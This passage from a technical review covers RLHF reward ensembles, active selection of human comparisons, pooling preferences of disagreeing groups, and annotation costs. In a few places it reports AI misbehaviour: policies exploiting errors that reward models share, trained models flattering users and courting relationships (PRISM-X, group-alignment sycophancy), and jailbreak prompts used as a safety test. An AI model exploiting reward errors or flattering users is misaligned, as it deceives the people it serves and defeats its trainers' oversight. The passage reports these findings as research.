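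| What the ratings measured | One judge | Five judges, averaged | Unlimited judges, projected | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting verifiable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Natural language use | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Freedom from hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For verifiable requirements, averaging two judges was enough to match people's ratings better than another person did. For the other two qualities, averaging even an unlimited number of similar judges would match people's ratings slightly less well than another person did. Averaging moves the ratings towards the judges' shared view, which differs from the view people share. On natural language use, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did (0.36 in both cases), but agreed with people much less (0.21).

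A held-out model judge is a weaker substitute for people. Like a gold model, it can hide errors that it shares with the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge's errors are unrelated to the ensemble's, those errors look exactly like an error shared by all members, so the ensemble looks worse than it is. Two outside sources with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

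That leaves human labels for most open-ended tasks. People also make correlated errors, but Kohli estimates that ten annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the estimate for the nine model judges. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from 100, so the estimate can't account for an annotator's habits across many items.

A modest number of labels can give a rough measure of shared error. Kohli's effective number stabilized after about 200 items, and Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between voting rules, although the benefit was small and inconsistent. The labels need to cover outputs from the trained policy, because ordinary outputs may contain few examples of the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

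## Using ensemble disagreement to choose what to ask people

Disagreement within an ensemble can show where the training data doesn't settle which output is better, so researchers also use it to decide which outputs annotators should compare next. This is a form of *active learning*, in which researchers use a model to help choose its own training examples so they can learn more from each label. Disagreement can't expose errors that all members of the ensemble share.

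### The query loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to reinforcement learning with neural networks. Annotators compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long. The software chose the clips in a loop:

1. It draws about ten times as many pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour as annotators will see.
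2. Each of three reward models predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in each pair.
3. The software calculates the variance of the three predictions and sends the pairs with the highest variance to annotators.
4. The reward models train on the answers, the policy trains on the average of their normalized scores, and the policy's new behaviour supplies the next candidates.

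Each of the three reward models is trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, which helps keep them different. Comparing the models' predicted preferences instead of their raw scores cancels out the arbitrary constant each model adds to its scores.

### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

A reward model may predict a 50% preference because it has seen too little data or because people really are split. More labels help only in the first case. Suppose three members make these predictions:

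| Pair | Predicted probabilities | Mean | Variance between members | Average of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close or contested | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, unfamiliar | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| C, obvious | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.0003 | 0.029 |

The last two columns sum to the total uncertainty about the next label, which is 0.25 for both A and B. The variance between members estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The last column estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if every member predicted exactly how often people prefer each option.

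The next label for pair A is equally likely to go either way, and the members already predict this, so the label would improve them little. For pair B, at least two of the three members must be wrong, and labels can show which. A rule that selects predictions near 50% does not distinguish between the two pairs, whereas the variance rule selects B.

### Mixed results on robots and games

To test the variance rule, Christiano and colleagues kept the ensemble but chose the questions at random. Simulated annotators, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, gave 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks but made the policy worse on others. Gleave and Irving later put the share of tasks it helped at about three quarters.

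Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, since the reward models can disagree about a pair that doesn't matter to the policy. They also found that the timing of the questions matters. When all the labels came from the start of training, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

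In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) investigated why the results were mixed. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, about 30 labels were enough to learn the task. Clarke tried four selection rules and two ways of estimating uncertainty, and none did significantly better than random selection. With so few labels, the uncertainty estimates were probably still poor.

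Clarke then filled half of the candidate pool with copies of a single pair. Random selection wasted questions on the copies and needed more labels, while selection by disagreement did about as well as before. Active selection also did better than random selection in a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where only about 1% of randomly generated clips earned a positive reward. That result comes from three training runs, and the advantage shrank when the software chose ten pairs at once without retraining.

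Clarke concludes that active selection helps when learning the reward takes many labels and informative behaviour is uncommon but does occur. If the agent never produces informative behaviour, no selection rule can help.

### A negative result for language models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested active selection on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the software about 93,000 comparisons with hidden labels. At each step, it looked at 16 random comparisons and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. The reward models had 417 million parameters and learned from different random halves of the data. The researchers compared random selection with three rules:

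- **Uncertainty sampling** picks the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.
- **Thompson sampling** picks one ensemble member at random and then the item to which that member gives the highest reward.
- **Maximum variance** picks the comparison on which the members' predicted preferences differ most, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Over five training runs, none of these rules gave significantly more accurate reward models than random selection, either on Reddit summaries or on news summaries that the models had not trained on. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling wasted labels on comparisons where people disagreed. The variance rule was supposed to avoid that, so they checked whether the variance identified the ensemble's mistakes.

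This required knowing the true probability of each preference, so they trained one reward model on the full dataset and used it as a simulated annotator, drawing labels at random from its predicted probabilities. They then trained new ensembles on some of these labels and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even in the best case, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Training members on different samples of the data raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly.

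The ensemble's average predictions were reasonably well calibrated, so they gave a roughly accurate estimate of how often it would be wrong overall. The ensemble was much worse at identifying which of its uncertain predictions more data would improve. Gleave and Irving suggest this is likely because all members start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because each member stays close to that starting point, but this also keeps the members similar. Eisenstein and colleagues later pretrained members separately, but they used the ensemble only to score outputs, not to choose questions.

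The experiment covers one fairly narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat. The software could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving point out that generating new pairs might increase the gains from active selection.

### Suggesting groups to compare

The groupwise interface adapts the variance rule to groups of clips. Kompatscher and colleagues use three small neural networks, each with two layers of 64 units and different starting values. The software scores two groups by

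s = v_between / (r × v_within + ε)

Here v_between is the networks' average disagreement about pairs with one clip from each group, and v_within is their average disagreement about pairs with both clips from the same group. The ratio r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If v_between is 0.12 and v_within is 0.02, groups of four and six clips have r = 1.5 and a score of 4, while groups of two and eight have r = 4 and a score of 1.5. The formula therefore favours groupings where the sizes are similar and the networks judge clips consistently within each group but not between groups.

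The interface suggests the highest-scoring comparisons, but Kompatscher and colleagues let annotators choose, because disagreement measures only how uncertain the networks' predictions are, not whether a comparison matters for the behaviour the annotator has in mind. The interface also hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence annotators' judgment.

Their simulations give some support for this choice. With the same number of pairs, following the suggestions worked worse than choosing groups by their true returns. The simulated annotator that chose its own groups often compared groups of similar quality, which the variance score would rarely have suggested. In the study with ten experts, the researchers asked participants to follow the suggestions two thirds of the time, so it can't show how well the suggestions work on their own.

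### What makes a comparison informative

More recent work on language models tries to choose pairs by more than uncertainty. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about a model's parameters. For a reward that depends on a single feature, a comparison contributes d² × p(1 − p) of Fisher information, where d is the difference in that feature between the two answers and p is the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

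Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of the feature. Two nearly identical answers with d = 0.2 contribute only 0.01, even though the choice between them is almost a coin toss. Answers with d = 2 contribute 0.42. At d = 6, the contribution falls to 0.09 because the winner is so obvious. The best comparisons are therefore between clearly different answers whose order is still somewhat uncertain.

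Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three language models and two datasets. Rules that maximized the combined information of a whole batch performed best and most consistently. They also avoid filling a batch with pairs that differ in the same way. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this redundancy by favouring varied prompts as well as uncertain comparisons, and reports that this substantially reduces the number of labels needed. Both papers study how to learn a better reward model with fewer labels, and the 2024 paper leaves the effect on a trained policy to future work.

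### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

The largest reported reduction in the feedback needed to train a policy comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small heads on a shared backbone predicts the preference in each pair, and the software selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the heads for feedback. Each head includes a second network with fixed random weights, which helps keep the heads different.

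One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asking people to choose between the first two would reveal almost nothing about the right answer.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000. The offline method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, whereas the new method updated the policy and reward model after every 64 labels. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both continuous updating and better questions. A fairer baseline for the selection rule also updated continuously but chose pairs at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing by disagreement brought a further large gain. The paper also projects a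 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels, but only by extrapolating from fitted curves.

All the feedback came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. The same reward model evaluated the final policies, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer them.

The result suggests that disagreement between ensemble members can be useful even when they share a pretrained model, contrary to what Gleave and Irving feared. The new experiment had many more members than theirs and let the software choose among newly generated answers from the policy. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the better result.

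### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that choosing the most uncertain pair of answers can make the trained model worse. Thirty language models answered each prompt, an ensemble estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, and a language-model judge labelled the chosen pair. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

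The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first column of results averages four benchmarks, and the second is the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

| How the software chose the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
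| Largest gap in randomly sampled quality estimates (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always the same large and small model, without labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair instead of selecting at random made no difference to the reward model and made the fine-tuned model worse. The two rules that selected for a large gap in quality produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The researchers think a clearly good answer paired with a clearly worse one gives a cleaner training signal.

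The method in the last row pairs answers from a large and a small Qwen model and assumes the large model's answer is better. It needs no labels, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. It did much worse with two other training algorithms and produced a poor reward model, so it is not a general replacement. But for DPO on common tasks, random selection may be too weak a baseline for judging how many labels active selection saves.

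### Random selection as a strong baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another rule that looks for large gaps, this time with DPO on new answers from the current policy. The rule first picks the prompts where the policy is most uncertain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. It uses the policy's own probabilities instead of an ensemble. The researchers tried it on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and reward models or language models supplied the labels and judged the results.

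Active selection barely improved win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models need little steering and that their own answers already vary enough. This may also explain the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues, whose thirty models probably produced answers that varied much more in quality than repeated answers from one policy.

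Active selection did seem to prevent some failed runs. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Results with random selection varied widely, with a collapse in some runs but not in others. The benefit of active selection was much smaller for the stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

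## Combining feedback from people who disagree

Collecting more labels can reduce disagreement among reward models, but it cannot resolve real disagreement among people about what the model should do. Each person may be right about what they want, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

The same formula therefore means different things for reward models and for people. Taking the minimum score across reward models guards against a model that overrates an output, while taking it across groups of people is a fairness rule that scores an output by the group it serves worst. Penalizing disagreement makes sense for reward models, but with people it lowers the score of an answer that greatly helps a few of them and makes no difference to the rest.

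### Three rules and three winners

Suppose two groups of people choose between answers A, B and C and never make a mistake. The first two rows of the table show how much each group values each answer, and the other rows show the results of three ways to combine their preferences.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 (60% of people) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value to group 2 (40% of people) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
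| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Average value | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Pooled comparisons rank A first, which group 1 prefers to both alternatives. B has the highest average because group 2 values it so highly. C is nobody's first choice, but it is the only answer that has some value to both groups.

The last two rows assume that a value of 1 means the same to both groups, which choices alone cannot establish. Dividing all of group 2's values by 10 would change none of its choices, but A would then have the highest average. Adding 10 to group 2's original values instead would make group 1 worse off whatever the answer, so the fairness rule would also favour A. Bradley-Terry training leaves this added constant arbitrary. That is a technical problem in an ensemble, but here the constant can change which group counts as worse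 off.

When people choose without error, their comparisons also don't show how strongly they feel. If group 2 valued B at 2 instead of 3, every comparison would come out the same, but B's average would fall to 0.8 and C would have the highest average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

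People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their error rates can supply some of the missing information. If both groups chose with a reliability of β = 1, group 2 would pick B over A 95% of the time, while group 1 would pick A over C only 55% of the time. A would then lose to both B and C in the pooled comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what is lost by learning from comparisons. Their *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves, so 1 is perfect. For values between 0 and 1 and one comparison per person, the best worst-case guarantee is

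β(e^β + 1) / (2(e^β − 1))

This is 1.31 when β is 2 and 5.0 when β is 10. More reliable annotators therefore make the worst case worse, because their choices show the order of their preferences but little about how strong those preferences are.

### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward-model training ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a voting method that scores each output by the average probability that a person prefers it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

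The result follows from the training loss, which is lowest when each output's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same competitors, so it also had more actual wins. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. With these scores, the reward model predicts that A beats B 63% of the time and C 57% of the time. These add up to 120%, which matches A's actual win rate of 60% against each.

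The individual predictions are slightly wrong, and more data would not correct them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues more generally that a type of reward model can fit every individual's preferences and still fail to fit the population's.

Borda counts also depend on which other outputs are in the comparison. Suppose developers add answer D, which group 1 values at 0.5 and group 2 at 1. Everyone prefers C to D, so adding D should not affect which answer wins. But C now wins 67% of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60%, so C gets the highest score even though most people prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of Borda voting that it can reject an option that would beat every other option head to head.

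People can also gain by lying. In the original example with three answers, group 2 could claim to prefer C to B. C would then win 70% of its comparisons on average and overtake A, so group 2 would get an answer it values at 1.5 instead of one it values at 0.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a college-admissions chatbot to show how pooling feedback can harm a minority. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot leave the grant out, which spares most users a small inconvenience but seriously harms students who need the money.

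### Whom developers ask and what they show them

The choice of annotators can greatly affect how models rank. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, mostly about values and controversial subjects, and to rate the answers. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this reflects what people chose to talk about, but differences remained when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

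The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing one model for everybody. They drew a sample of participants, picked the model that the sample rated highest, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller samples more often picked a worse model. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US population as a whole at least as well, but suited non-white people less well.

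No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may not be comparable between people. All the participants were also English-speaking crowdworkers.

Varied annotators can't show how their preferences differ if the answers they see are all alike. If a policy never writes answer B, no comparison can reveal that group 2 wants it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or individual autonomy versus economic security. Preferences varied widely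 within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them.

Taking several answers from one model did little to capture diverse values. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They then trained models towards particular values, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers and judge the results. Models trained on independent answers barely beat the original, even when the answers came from 21 different models, while those trained on answers written together won about 70–90% of comparisons with it. This shows that answers written together make values easier to learn, although people did not judge the trained models.

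Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, but in *Community Alignment* at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide.

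*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that choosing questions by their average benefit can also leave a minority's needs unmet, even when the labelling budget could have met everyone's. It proposes giving some groups more weight when selecting questions.

### Differences treated as noise

An ensemble designed for "diverse" feedback may be designed to remove the diversity. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, combine reward models for simulated robots by giving more weight to confident members. Each member turns a state and action into a normal distribution over a hidden representation, then calculates a reward from it. Training pulls these distributions strongly towards a fixed reference distribution. A member that knows little about an input stays close to the reference, so the researchers treat distance from it as confidence:

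Weight of member i = e^(KLᵢ) / Σ e^(KLⱼ)

Here KLᵢ is the KL divergence between member i's distribution and the reference. If two members have divergences of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%.

The feedback came from 100 simulated, imperfect annotators. On a walking task, an existing algorithm scored about 1,000 with a perfect annotator but only about half that with these 100. The new method scored close to 1,000 with the same 100 annotators. Simple averaging made training much less stable, and a single reward model did clearly worse than the ensemble.

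However, all 100 annotators had the same true reward. They differed in how random and short-sighted their choices were, how often they picked the wrong option by mistake (up to 20% of the time) and how readily they declared a tie. Every disagreement was therefore an error, and removing it was right. The method cannot distinguish such errors from the sincere preferences of a minority like group 2.

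### One reward model per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the groups' preferences separate and then apply the fairness rule. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and researchers have to choose the number of groups. It works in three steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
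2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat the first two steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Train the policy with PPO, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average.

To test this, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing tastes. They first trained a single reward model on feedback from one pair of these groups, mixed in different proportions.

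| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to push accuracy for the minority below chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive.

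The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained policy to the starting model, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because the researchers appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers of people from both groups. The gain there is much smaller than the largest gain, which is over the single reward trained on ten times as many people from the first group as from the second. The first group lost at most about one percentage point compared with any single-reward policy. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

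In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. Neither group cared much about the other's goal, so the policy could satisfy both without compromise. The example with A, B and C is harder because group 1 has to give up 0.2 for group 2 to gain 1.5.

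The fairness rule also ignores how many people are in each group. If group 2 were 1% of the population, the rule would still favour C, although A would have an average value of 0.99 and C only 0.81. *MPO* (2025) also notes that using several reward models and reinforcement learning takes substantial resources, and that training can be unstable when the policy has to balance competing goals.

### Distributions, individuals and juries

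Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each output. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is

P = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, P is 92%. If both are 2, P is only 64%. A wide distribution can therefore explain why people split over an output, and it stays wide however much data the researchers collect.

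The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers did not give the reward model the instruction behind each label. The outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the model detected the conflict.

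They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, a cautious rule similar to taking the minimum. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of tests with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The best version using the cautious rule did so in 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The test only scored existing answers and did not train a new policy, and the conflict was between two instructions, not two social groups.

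A wide distribution shows that an answer divides people, but not who is on each side or whether the same people disagree each time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes a small ensemble in which each member represents a consistent viewpoint. For every pair of answers, the share of members that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, three members with group 1's preferences and two with group 2's would satisfy this. The method doesn't require a record of who gave which label, and each member can be used to train a separate policy.

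Other methods infer what each person wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one network summarizes several of a person's past comparisons as a set of numbers, z. The reward model then scores outputs given z, so the same answer can get different scores for different people. Each person's rewards can end up on a different scale, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone, so the researchers add a step that keeps the rewards within a common range. They report improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods on simulated robots and two language tasks. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a design that reduces the influence of z when evidence about a person is weak.

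If the policy can give different people different answers, it may not have to compromise. Giving A to group 1 and B to group 2 produces an average value of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the best single answer.

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to remove a comment from a website. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such decisions that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a comment. A website's moderators specify a jury, for example six men and six women. The software repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines the results. Its average error in predicting one person's rating of a comment was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

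In a test of jury learning with 18 moderators, the juries they chose had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset and changed 14% of the classifications. The method makes the choice of whose views count visible, but no easier. In the example, giving 60% of the seats to group 2 would be enough to reverse every majority vote. Gordon and colleagues used jury learning to classify comments, not to train a policy.

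### Tests with real groups and individuals

Real groups are much less uniform than simulated ones. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of the same answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a reward model for conservatives would still average over people who often disagree.

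The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement by fine-tuning seven language models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229 and taking the majority vote by 0.158. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as taking the majority vote. Averaging worked almost as well without the extra examples, so the benefit seems to come from information that majority voting discards. However, GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity by a single standard, so lower toxicity doesn't show that any minority was better served.

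*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that training a model on one group's views also changes how readily it flatters or agrees with users. These changes differ between groups and can cancel out in an average. The paper's training data kept only the most popular answer within each group, so it could leave out the answers of a large minority.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the clearest evidence of a gain for the worst-served group without a loss for others. Their policy uses each person's group memberships, which can overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. A policy that treats everyone alike gave the worst-served group about 78% of the value it could get from its own best fixed mix of coffees (a distortion of 1.28), while their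 policy gave it about 93% (a distortion of 1.08). Distortion also fell in every other group they evaluated. However, the method requires people's group memberships when it serves them, and choosing between four coffees is far simpler than writing answers.

The largest test with people suggests that personal models add little beyond varied feedback. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four models, without telling them which was which. All four were based on Llama, and three used PRISM data or personal information in different ways. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first answer, and how they rated the whole conversation compared with the original model.

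| Model | Preferred first answer | Rating difference (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's own preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Told about the person in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the pooled preferences of a varied population. Learning individual preferences added only about 1.5 points. These are averages over all participants, so people with unusual tastes may have gained more or less. Both trained models also wrote longer answers, flattered people more and did more to build a relationship with them. Participants rewarded these behaviors, which the researchers warn could be harmful over time.

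The same study casts doubt on tests with simulated people. Given each participant's profile and all four conversations, GPT-4o predicted how that person had ranked the models. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 68.8% for a prediction based on the person's own ratings. It reproduced most of the overall ranking, so simulated annotators may be adequate for comparing average popularity. Tests with them are much weaker evidence for methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which must infer groups of similar people from individual choices.

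## What annotation costs and what it buys

Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive, and labelling time accounts for only part of the expense. Developers therefore must choose whether to pay for more labels, better labels, labels from a language model, or more reward models trained on the labels they already have.

### From contract to usable label

Before annotators can compare two answers, developers have to find a supplier, agree on a contract and write instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases. They also need an interface and a running copy of the current model to produce the answers. Suppliers book work in popular subjects such as coding and mathematics weeks ahead.

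The labels then arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. They hope the model improves by week four or five, but a team doing this for the first time may still be struggling when the contract ends. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model.

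*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) breaks down the cost of a much smaller project, which collected hate-speech labels rather than preferences. The researchers paid $416 for 5,000 labels, or 8.3 cents each. The main labelling phase accounted for 52%, a test and a pilot for 23%, and the recruitment platform's fee for 25%. These sums leave out the researchers' own work on guidelines and software.

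Comparing two answers usually costs more. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Together, the annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that one comparison costs $1.30 in labour. They divided the crowdworker cost of an earlier dataset, at least $60,000, by the number of examples in it. The estimate is rough because that dataset came from attempts to make a model misbehave, not from ordinary comparisons.

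Expert work is far more expensive. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The tasks also take longer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and then another worker reviewed it. If a task like this took a lawyer three hours at $400 an hour, it would cost $1,200 before the review, about the same as 920 comparisons at $1.30 each.

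AI laboratories disclose little about annotation. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Some of the best spending figures come from financial documents seen by the news site The Information. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, which supplies expert annotators, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The figures don't show how much of the money bought preferences rather than grading criteria or tests.

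### What accuracy is worth

A slow annotator can be cheaper than a fast one if the extra time makes the labels accurate enough. A simple model shows roughly how much accuracy must improve to make up for the extra time.

Suppose two outputs are close in quality, with a small gap g between their true scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an error-free label would favour the better output with a probability of about 0.5 + g/4. Now suppose that annotators record this judgment correctly with probability p and otherwise reverse it, whichever output is better. The probability that the label favours the better output becomes

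0.5 + (2p − 1) × g/4

When the choice between two responses is close to even and an annotator records it correctly with probability p, errors multiply the signal by 2p − 1 but leave the random variation about the same. Detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels, so each label carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as an error-free one.

This is 0.16 at an accuracy of 70% and 0.25 at 75%. The extra five percentage points make each label worth 56% more, so a developer who pays annotators by the minute could allow 94 seconds per comparison instead of 60 and break even.

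In the model, if three people label the same pair and each is independently right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The table compares this with other ways to use the labels.

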